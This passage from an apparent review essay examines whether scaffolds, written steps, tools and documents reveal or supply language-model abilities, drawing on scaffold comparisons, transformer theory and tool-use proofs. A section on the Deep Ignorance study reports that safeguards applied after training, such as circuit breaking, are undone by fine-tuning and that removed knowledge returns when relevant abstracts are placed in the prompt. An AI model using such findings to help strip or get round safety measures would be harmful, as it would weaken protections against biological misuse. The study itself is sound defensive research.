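Memory management keeps the history within the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. When the history grows too long, the scaffold typically asks the model to summarise the older part, which loses information but lets the work continue. When Wang and colleagues switched off summaries and capped the input at 65,536 tokens, Qwen's history overflowed in 67 of 72 attempts at the browser tasks, and its average score fell from 0.44 to 0.05. Under the models' normal limits, the commercial and open-source scaffolds in the same study summarised in only 2–5% of attempts, so summarising matters mainly for very long tasks.

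A scaffold can also collect several attempts and select one. The extra attempts add computation, but the selection adds very little information, since picking one of 256 attempts takes at most 8 bits, and often those bits come from the model itself. In a majority vote, for example, the scaffold returns the model's most common answer. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over 100 attempts will almost always be right. If it gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, extra attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. Selecting the correct answer then requires a separate check, such as running a program's tests.

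Some scaffold features add neither information nor computation, and matter only because they can hinder the model. Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function, so that models had to find a tool and then call it through a wrapper, but the models kept calling the tools directly by name. On 32 medical calculation tasks, the scaffold rejected such calls in 95 of Qwen's 96 attempts. Qwen used three times as many tokens and got the same score.

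### Written steps and serial computation

The theory of transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, complicates the claim that scaffolds only reveal abilities. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build on the results of the one before, so the number of layers limits the length of a chain of dependent operations, regardless of the input's length. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the chain can continue.

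A model might be asked for the final order of five cups after a list of swaps. If it can write down the new order after each swap, each step is easy. A model that answers at once must combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers, even if there are thousands of them.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey how theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, where each gate can take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial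 time. Each class contains the one before it:

AC⁰ ⊊ TC⁰ ⊆ L ⊆ P

The results for transformers depend on how precisely the network stores numbers. Researchers commonly assume that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, *n*. The table below gives the main results under this assumption. The rows for linear and polynomial numbers of steps also assume a slightly idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens.

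| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than about *n*² time |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

Much of this comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), which concludes that a logarithmic number of steps adds little and that many sequential problems may need a linear number. With linearly many steps, transformers can recognise all regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one pass. Tracking the five cups is an example, with their 120 possible orders as the states. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and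 colleagues, 2024) tested similar predictions on four arithmetic problems. On the three that it classes as inherently serial, transformers could represent the correct function only with written steps.

Part of this account depends on a conjecture. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. If the two were equal, a transformer whose width grew polynomially with the input could solve every problem in P without writing out any intermediate steps. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which would mean that some problems do require a long chain of steps.

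Other gains from written steps have been proved without relying on a conjecture. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that transformers allowed *r*(*n*)¹⁺ᵋ steps can solve strictly more problems than those allowed *r*(*n*), for any ε above zero, provided *r*(*n*) is at least *n*. They start from two known facts. A transformer with *t* steps can carry out any computation that takes time *t*, and an ordinary computer can simulate that transformer in at most about *t*³ time. Because computers can provably solve more problems when given more time, transformers with *t*⁹ steps can solve more than those with *t*.

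To narrow that gap, Le and colleagues pad the inputs with meaningless symbols, so that the same amount of work is smaller relative to the input length. If a slight increase in steps never helped, they could use this padding to prove that larger and larger increases didn't help either, eventually contradicting the *t*⁹ version.

The time bounds from Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a transformer of fixed size can solve more problems with written steps than without them. An ordinary computer can simulate such a network without written steps in roughly *n*² time. Some problems can be solved in *n*³ time but provably not in roughly *n*², so no fixed-size transformer can solve them without written steps, but one with *n*³ steps can. It is still unknown whether extra width could always replace extra steps.

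These theorems establish which computations some setting of the weights could perform as inputs grow without limit, not what a model will learn in training. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their positive results do not imply that a transformer can learn to use written steps well. Training may also fail to produce a method that works without written steps. For example, integer multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theory does not rule out a transformer that states the product of two 20-digit numbers immediately. When current models need written working to multiply, it is probably because their training never produced a parallel method. Bai and colleagues' small network, which learned to multiply four-digit numbers without any working, is consistent with that explanation.

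### Did the steps reveal the ability or supply it?

People who argue that the model had the ability all along point out that neither a prompt to show its working nor a general loop supplies the method. One popular coding scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line, and its developers advertise it as a 100-line agent. Whatever the system knows about programming has to come from the model's weights or from the files it is working on. Similarly, when people do long multiplication on paper, the knowledge of how to multiply is theirs.

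The opposing argument is that a procedure is useless without some means of carrying it out. A network that stores the rule for updating five cups, but has to answer immediately, may be unable to apply the rule a thousand times. On this view, the written steps add no knowledge but change what the network can compute, as memory does for a computer.

The theory also shows why the weights don't account for everything that written steps make possible. Transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any computer, so in principle someone could build a small one that only runs whatever program appears in its input. Given a chess program, it would play chess, even though its weights contained nothing about chess and the whole method came from the person who wrote the prompt.

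It therefore makes sense to call an ability latent when the prompt and scaffold supply computation but no method, and to report how much computation was used. The amount matters because a model might fix a bug when given 100 calls but not when given 10. If it fails with 10, the tester has not shown that the model lacks the ability, because anyone willing to pay for more calls could still get the bug fixed.

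### Experiments with a fixed model

We can't work out from theory how much a better scaffold helps with ordinary tasks. METR, a US organisation that tests AI agents, published an early comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Post-Training Enhancements* (2024). It reported that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4, which changed the model's weights rather than the scaffold, had raised an agent's score on METR's tasks by about 26 percentage points. METR's own improvements to the scaffold and tools raised it by about 8.

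*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger scaffold effects. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 of these questions, three times each, with three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. The second had the model write a plan and then carry it out with a fresh prompt. The third used the same model as a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold.

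That figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault on the model provider's side. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and most of the missing ones involved Claude models with the two planning scaffolds. Leaving out the failed runs seems fair if the fault was random, but it occurred when the system fetched web pages, so it may have been more common on questions that needed many pages. In that case, leaving out the failed runs would make the planning scaffolds look too good.

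The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points may therefore partly reflect a better way of getting outside information. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the harder questions, the plan-then-execute version scored 86% and the three-role version 75%. A scaffold's structure can therefore affect scores even when the tools are the same.

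Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, this held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where they were 26, 22 and 28. GPT-5.5 had gaps of only 4 and 6 points. A stronger model may no longer need help with easy tasks but still benefit from it on harder ones.

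Coding experiments published in October 2026 found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks from real software projects. The agents had no network access except to the model. GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% of the tasks depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 96.0% and 97.7%. The weakest model, Inkling, varied more, from 84.1% to 91.6%. The paper attributes 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model.

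Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. Language models' outputs usually vary somewhat between runs, so some tasks flip between success and failure even when nothing has changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, a repeat run flipped 13% of outcomes at the median. Changing the scaffold also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%.

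No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Code sends the model much longer instructions than mini-SWE-agent does, but on the other 445 tasks their average scores over four models differed by only 0.2 points. Costs differed more, by up to a factor of three or four for one model.

Liu and Han did find effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. When the model's reply hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode did not. Replies hit the limit in 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of those runs failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, although the two were within 2 points of each other on the larger set.

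Zhang, Xu and colleagues (May 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between similarly strong models, and that a score means little unless its publisher says which scaffold produced it. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no retries, checks or memory management. The improved one added retries and shorter inputs, and the full one also had checks and a way to return to earlier states. The percentages of tasks solved were as follows.

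| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

### Splitting the variance

All these studies ask how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Wang and colleagues write the score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on repeat run σ as a sum:

*y* = μ + α(*m*) + β(*h*) + γ(*m*, *h*) + ε(*m*, *h*, σ)

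Here μ is the overall average score, α is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and β is the same for the scaffold. The interaction γ is what remains of a model-scaffold pair's average after subtracting those three terms, and it shows whether a scaffold suits one model better than another. ε is the difference between one run's score and the average for its pair.

The overall average score in Zhang and colleagues' grid is 58.1. GLM-5.1 averages 0.1 points above that, and the full scaffold averages 5.1 points above it. Together these effects predict a score of 63.2 for the pair. The actual score was 65.5, and the 2.3-point difference is the interaction between model and scaffold. Across the grid, the variance (the mean squared effect) is 16.7 for the scaffold, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction.

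Zhang and colleagues report that scaffold variance was 7.8 times model variance. They computed scaffold variance by taking the variance across scaffolds for each model and averaging over the models. They computed model variance by taking the variance across models for each scaffold and averaging over the scaffolds. Wang and colleagues prove that both averages include the interaction between scaffold and model. The ratio is therefore (16.7 + 1.8) / (0.6 + 1.8), where 16.7 is the variance from scaffolds alone, 0.6 is the variance from models alone, and 1.8 is the interaction. Without the interaction, the ratio would be about 30.

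Neither ratio is very stable, because the model variance is so small that chance could account for most of it. If the results changed between repeat runs on 7% to 13% of tasks, roughly as in Liu and Han's experiments on the same benchmark, three identical models would appear to have a variance of about 1.2 to 2.2 in a grid of this size, compared with the measured 2.4, which includes the interaction. The scaffold variance is far too large to explain this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these three scaffolds differed, but only weak evidence of how many times more they mattered than the models.

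The 0.3% from Dan and colleagues is also easy to misread because it is a share of the variance in individual successes and failures, most of which is unrelated to average scores. The choice of task accounts for 31.7% of that variance, and the remaining variation from one task and run to another accounts for 65.0%. The model, the scaffold and their interaction together account for only 3.3%. Wang and colleagues instead split the variance of average scores, which excludes differences between tasks. Averaged over four types of medical task, they attribute 58% to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction and 18% to repeat runs.

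The three studies are easier to compare if we keep only the model, scaffold and interaction parts and rescale them to add up to 100%.

| | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 71% | 15% | 15% |

The shares in the first two rows still contain some chance variation, because each of Zhang and colleagues' cells averages only two runs and each of Dan and colleagues' cells comes from one. But the disagreement is real, and it comes much more from the choice of models and scaffolds than from the arithmetic.

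### Why the results disagree

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which made the model share small. Dan and colleagues included Inkling, whose average solve rate was about 8 percentage points lower than that of the other two models, and that difference produced most of their model share. Neither choice is wrong, but whether the scaffold matters more than the model depends on which models and scaffolds are compared.

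The weakest scaffold in the comparison matters just as much. About half of the average gain in Zhang and colleagues' grid comes from replacing the minimal scaffold with the improved one. Yet mini-SWE-agent is also minimal, and it kept up with Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests. The 50-step limit in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may explain the difference. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. Under a tight limit, a scaffold that wastes steps will fail tasks it could have finished with more steps.

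A scaffold can also seem badly designed when it is only badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

How much the scaffold matters also depends on the task. In Wang and colleagues' study, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variance on questions about long patient histories, where the system had to find evidence too far back to fit in one input. Scaffolds differ in how they find such evidence. On Dan and colleagues' coding tasks, however, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% with every scaffold, so no scaffold could improve much on another.

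Starace also switched off reasoning before each reply for every model, while Dan and colleagues used the highest reasoning setting. A scaffold that demands a written plan may mostly replace reasoning the model would otherwise have done unprompted. Liu and Han have one piece of evidence for this. When they switched off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the two larger scaffolds. With only 45 tasks, these changes could be due to chance.

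Small samples probably also explain some of the larger published effects. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points. With 445 tasks, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Studies that run each pair once on a few dozen tasks can easily report a gap that would disappear in a repeat run.

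### What a better scaffold changes

Some of the studies looked beyond scores, and their evidence mostly favours the view that scaffolds reveal abilities the model already has. Liu and Han compared which files an agent edited in two attempts at the same task, using a measure that equals 1 when the sets of files are identical. The measure was 0.80 for two runs with the same model and scaffold, 0.79 when the scaffold changed, and 0.74 when the model changed. The model seems to influence how the system approaches a problem more than the scaffold does.

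Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds differed more in how often the system delivered an answer than in how good the answers were. They compared the scaffolds separately for each of five models on two types of task. In eight of the ten cases, average scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on the questions that every scaffold answered. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 0.54. A system that runs out of time or never writes its answer file gets no credit for anything the model worked out.

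A low score from a single scaffold is therefore also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quoted results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. A tester with only the standard result would have underestimated the system by almost 30 points. Whether the model already had the ability to earn all of those points depends on what the adaptation contained. If it only let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, the method for solving the puzzles came from the weights. If it also included advice on how to solve such puzzles, some of the method came from the people who wrote that advice.

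## When does a tool or a document supply an ability the weights lack?

A tool or document that provides computation, information or access to the world supplies an ability only if the model couldn't have produced the same result without it.

### A string the model can only guess

Lin and Xu prove in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a tool can enlarge a model's empirical support, the set of outputs whose probability reaches a threshold ε. Their proof relies on a *random oracle*, an imaginary device that cryptographers treat as an idealised hash function. The oracle returns a string of *m* random bits for each new input, and the same string whenever that input is repeated.

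The task is to write a solution containing the oracle's string for a particular input. Two systems use the same language model, but only one can call the oracle, and it gets the string in a single call. The other has to guess, and is right with probability 2^−*m*. If *p* is the probability of a correct solution *y* with the tool and *q* the probability without it, then

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × 2^−*m*

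Suppose the system with the tool writes the correct solution half the time. If the string has 6 bits, the text-only system's probability of writing it is 0.5/64, or about 0.8%, so a 1% threshold already separates the two systems. With 20 bits, the text-only probability is about one in two million. With 256 bits, the output length of the hash function SHA-256, it is about 4 × 10^−78.

The theorem also requires that every output whose probability reaches ε without the tool still reaches ε with it. Lin and Xu's argument for this holds for ordinary support, where any probability above zero counts, but not for a fixed threshold. They argue that a system with a tool can always choose not to call it, and can therefore still write anything the text-only system could. Suppose a model writes out a correct solution by hand in 30% of its attempts, but calls an interpreter in 95% of attempts once it has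 one. The handwritten solution now appears in only 1.5% of attempts (30% of the remaining 5%), so it drops out of the empirical support at a threshold of 2%.

The theorem needs only one threshold and one family of problems, so it still holds if the support counts only correct outputs. On the oracle problems, the text-only system almost never has a correct output above the threshold, so adding the tool can remove almost none from the support. A scaffold that disabled the tool on a random half of attempts would give a more general guarantee. Every text-only output would keep at least half its old probability, so any output that reached ε before would still reach ε/2.

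A more important limitation is that the random oracle supplies information, not computation. Nobody can work out its string by reasoning, so the same proof would apply to a file of random numbers that only one system can open. A Python interpreter, by contrast, supplies computation. SHA-256 is a published algorithm that repeats a fixed series of additions and bit operations 64 times. A model could in principle follow it by writing out each step, so the factor of 2^−*m* applies only to a model that guesses.

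The two systems in the proof also have identical weights. The extra ability therefore belongs to the model and tool together, and disappears without the tool.

### Strategies that fit within a token budget

Lin and Xu's separate argument about computation limits how much text the system can use. They treat all outputs that carry out the same algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is in a system's *feasible support* under a budget of *B* tokens if at least one such output has a probability above zero and uses at most *B* tokens, counting the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool.

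A Python loop that checks ten million candidates takes a few dozen tokens to write, but writing out all ten million checks in English would exceed any practical token budget. Lin and Xu conclude that for any budget, some problems are large enough that a system with an interpreter has strategies a text-only system lacks.

They treat the number of tokens in the code as constant, which underestimates it when the input is long. In the multiplication example, suppose that each digit takes one token and each written single-digit product takes five. Ignoring the additions, a budget of 16,384 tokens is enough to multiply two 56-digit numbers by hand. With Python, both numbers appear in the question and again in the code, and the product appears in the tool's output and again in the answer, so the same budget limits the system to numbers of about 2,000 digits.

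Feasible support also concerns strategies rather than answers. A text-only model can't add up the whole numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time, but it can get the total in one line with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Proving that a problem is out of reach without a tool would require ruling out every shorter method, and the theorem doesn't do that. The definition doesn't require reliability either, since any probability above zero is enough.

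### Maths problems with and without Python

Lin and Xu also compared the two kinds of system on competition maths, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations. Omni-MATH-512 contains the 512 hardest problems in a larger collection that software can grade reliably. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

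| | Text only, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME25 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts are just two and three problems. Omni-MATH-512 is better evidence. The system with Python solved problems that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts, and these made up 15.4% of the set. Only the text-only model solved another 1.8%, about nine problems. Those nine may be due to chance, or they may be the kind of loss that the proof does not rule out.

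The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Python. Lin and Xu trained the system with Python by reinforcement learning on 10,000 maths problems. They trained a text-only version in the same way, but they label the text-only model in this comparison just Qwen3 8B, which suggests it is the original model. Part of the gap could therefore come from the training. Testing the trained system with the interpreter switched off would have helped to separate the two effects. Answers were also limited to 16,384 tokens, which is more likely to cut off long calculations in text than short programs.

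In Lin and Xu's tests on Omni-MATH, a Python interpreter helped even on the least algorithmic problems, as rated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system with Python led the one without it by about 9 points at 256 attempts on those problems, and by more on the most algorithmic ones.

One example shows how the weights and a tool can divide the work. A polygon has *m* sides of one length and *n* sides of another, and its corners lie on a circle of a given size. The task is to count the pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers up to 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model reduced the geometry to a single equation, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and returned 940. The equation came from the weights, and a calculator would have been little help without it. The interpreter ran the tests, which were far too many to do by hand.

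### When a tool's memory matters

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some tools add almost no computing power to recurrent models, which carry a fixed amount of memory from one token to the next. A model with *B* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*B* different states. If a tool also has a limited number of states and accepts only a fixed set of commands, a slightly larger model can track both the original model's state and the tool's, so it doesn't need the tool.

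The extra memory needed, in bits, is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of tool states. A tool that records only whether the input contained an odd or even number of 1s has two states, so the extra memory is about one bit.

With an unlimited tape, a model acting as a small controller can carry out any computation that a computer can, even if the model can only read a cell, write a cell or move one cell left or right. Without a tool, a controller needs at least 2^20 states (about a million) to check whether two 20-bit strings are equal, but one fixed controller with a tape can compare strings of any length.

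When Zubić and colleagues say that a limited tool adds almost nothing, they mean that some other model could do the same job without it. The model connected to the tool may still need it. Their measure also counts only working memory, not the size of the model's fixed description. A read-only list of a billion birthplaces never changes state, so a model that replaced it would need almost no extra working memory, but it would have to contain all the birthplaces.

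### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, calculate what storing facts in the weights costs. In their setting, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings. If it must be able to store any possible set of facts about *N* people, it needs at least one setting for each set, which gives

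*P* ≥ (*N* / *b*) × Σ log₂ *V*(*a*)

where *V*(*a*) is the number of values that attribute *a* can take and the sum runs over the attributes.

Houliston and colleagues' experiments describe each person by four attributes, with 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. That gives about 2.5 billion combinations, so describing one person takes about 31 bits. They cite an empirical estimate that language models store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model would need about 16 parameters per person, or 125 billion for 8 billion people. Facts that follow patterns need fewer parameters. When they made members of the same family share addresses and occupations, smaller models could memorise the data.

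They prove that when a model looks facts up, the number of parameters it needs doesn't depend on the number of people. A transformer with eight blocks can identify which attribute the question is about, write the start of a database query, copy the name from the question, and copy the result into its answer. None of these steps requires the weights to store facts about the person. The proof assumes that questions and answers fit in the model's input, and it shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

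In training experiments on small transformers with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, models that had to memorise facts needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact, roughly twice what the 2-bit estimate implies. For models with a database, the number of parameters needed stopped rising at around 1,000 facts.

Below that point, however, the models with a database had mostly memorised the answers. When Houliston and colleagues connected them to a database of new facts, these models did worse than one that gave the same answer to every question. Above about 1,000 facts, memorising became harder than learning to query, and accuracy held up on new databases. A system can therefore call a tool and answer correctly even when the answers come from the weights.

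The same study also used pre-trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. With enough facts in the training set, they learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps. Memorising took more steps as the number of facts grew. This suggests the models were already close to being able to look things up, whereas the invented facts were new to them.

### Models that never read the material

Invented biographies make it easy to track what a model has been taught, but developers also want to know whether real knowledge can be kept out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing certain biology documents from the training data, then training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of documents in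 the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to put back documents that the blocklist had flagged by mistake.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on background knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous biology but is not itself dangerous. Models can often answer these questions without knowing the subject, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate completion test, they scored each answer by itself so that the model could not compare the options. Random guessing would score about 25% on both tests.

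EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the public page for the unfiltered model, lists the scores below as percentages. MMLU is a general knowledge test. Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training are applied after the main training. Circuit breaking is meant to scramble the network's internal processing of chosen topics.

| | Multiple choice | Completion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
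| Milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strictest filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 |

Judging by these scores, the model in the last row seems to lack at least as much biology knowledge as the filtered ones. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special biology content, the scores of the model with circuit breaking quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't improve. The articles could hardly have taught the missing biology, so the model with circuit breaking must still have had that knowledge in latent form, whereas the filtered models mostly lacked it.

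O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on the biology papers. The models' scores rose but were still below the unfiltered model's after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think obtaining good data would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

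Putting the material in the prompt was much faster. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with and without its abstract. EleutherAI's blog post on the project, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. The remaining gap may mean that a model does best when it can combine the text in its prompt with knowledge in its weights.

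This was an easy reading test. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the relevant abstract, and each prompt contained exactly that abstract. A real search might return ten irrelevant papers, and a practical task might require facts from several sources and the judgement to combine them. The result shows that a document can restore missing facts, but it doesn't show how much of an expert's ability the model regains with them.

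The models with circuit breaking give the best evidence of what the weights contribute. They often failed the questions even when they were given the answer, because circuit breaking had damaged their ability to process the topic. Fine-tuning undid the damage, and no model in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. So a document supplied the ability only when the model's weights still allowed it to use the document.

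### Translating from one grammar book

Translation requires more of a model than finding an answer in an abstract. Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark by Tanzer and colleagues, tests translation between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the benchmark's materials are a full grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang-English sentence pairs. Tanzer and colleagues also made shorter extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens to fit more models' inputs.

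A model that has never seen Kalamang cannot work out the language's word for "house" by reasoning. The vocabulary has to come from the materials, just as the oracle's string has to come from the oracle. The model's earlier training supplies its knowledge of English and its ability to match a new sentence to similar examples and notice what changes between two sentences.

Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested where the improvement came from and found that most of it came from the grammar's example sentences, while the explanations added little. Language models see translated sentence pairs throughout training and are good at continuing a pattern from examples. They are less often able to work as a linguist would, reading a chapter on verb endings and applying its rules to an unfamiliar sentence. Two documents with much the same information can therefore help a model by different amounts, depending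 on what its weights let it do with each.

The benchmark also becomes less informative over time. *SIEVE* (2026), which used the 50,000-token version, notes that a single grammar book makes up nearly all the Kalamang material on the internet. The paper avoids printing examples to keep them out of training data. If a newer model was trained on the book, giving it the book again might only elicit an ability it already has, though the same book could supply that ability to a model that wasn't trained on it.

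### Tools that act on the world

Lin and Xu extend their argument informally to search engines, external memory and interactive environments such as games. A text-only model would have to guess what the environment returns, and the more uncertain the reply, the less likely it is to guess correctly. The argument covers what a system learns from its environment but not how it changes that environment. If a text-only model happened to write the exact confirmation number a bank would have sent, it still would not have transferred any money.

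For actions like this, pass@k on text measures the wrong thing, because no output counts as a success until something outside the model responds to it. The tool supplies access, often through a password or a permission. A browser logged in to a company's bank account lets the system pay invoices, which the same model and software cannot do without the login.

The weights still affect how well the system uses its access. Sending a fixed payment takes a few lines of code, but deciding which of 40 invoices are genuine requires reading them. Whether the tool supplies "the ability to make payments" depends on which of these tasks the phrase refers to.

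### A replacement test

An evaluator can find out where an ability comes from by replacing each part of the system in turn with something much simpler. The evaluator first fixes a task, a standard of success and a budget, and checks that the full system succeeds. In one run, a short script replaces the model and uses the same tool. In another, the model stays and a dummy tool replaces the real one, accepting calls but returning nothing useful.

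| | Works with a blank tool | Fails with a blank tool |
|---|---|---|
| Works with a script instead of the model | Either part is enough | The tool supplies the ability |
| Fails with a script instead of the model | The weights supply the ability | The task needs both |

The product of two 20-digit numbers falls in the top right. A script can pick out the two numbers and pass them to Python, but a model that must answer immediately with a blank interpreter will almost certainly fail. The polygon problem probably falls in the bottom right, since a short general script wouldn't find the equation and the model couldn't write out 10,000 tests. When both replacements fail, other methods are needed to determine how much the model and the tool each contributed.

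Zhou and Li (2026) come close to running both replacements in *SCOPE*. Their system proves statements in elementary mathematics and checks the proofs with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A language model with 135 million parameters plans each proof by choosing operations from a list of 194. A symbolic engine does the arithmetic for each operation, and a compiler turns the finished plan into a Lean proof.

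When the model had to write the whole proof, it proved none of the 218 test problems. When the compiler wrote the proof from the model's plan, the system proved 117. In that setup, the model chose each operation from a description of the problem that was one step out of date. Giving it the engine's current state raised the total to 191. When Zhou and Li gave the compiler the correct plans instead of the model's, it produced valid proofs for all 218. The tools could therefore express every proof, and the remaining 27 failures came from the model's choice of plan.

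Correct plans do not count as a simple script, because they contain the solutions. A script that chose operations at random would almost never succeed. In a later version of the system with 220 operations, even a five-step plan has more than 10^24 possible combinations of operations and values. By this test, the task needs both the model and the tools. But Zhou and Li designed the operations for these kinds of problem, so the list already contains much of the method. A script with a few sensible rules for each kind of problem might do much better than a random one.

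The result therefore depends on how much the script may contain. If its length is unlimited, it can include the solutions or another language model. An evaluator should limit the length beforehand and keep the test questions from whoever writes the script. Failure then shows only that the scripts people tried were inadequate. A small, weak language model is another useful replacement, particularly when the script fails only because it can't parse the question.

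O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model connected to a search tool may add little if hazardous information is easy to find with the tool, because people could use the tool themselves. This argument is reasonable when a person only needs to find a page, but it is weaker when they couldn't understand the page without the model's help.

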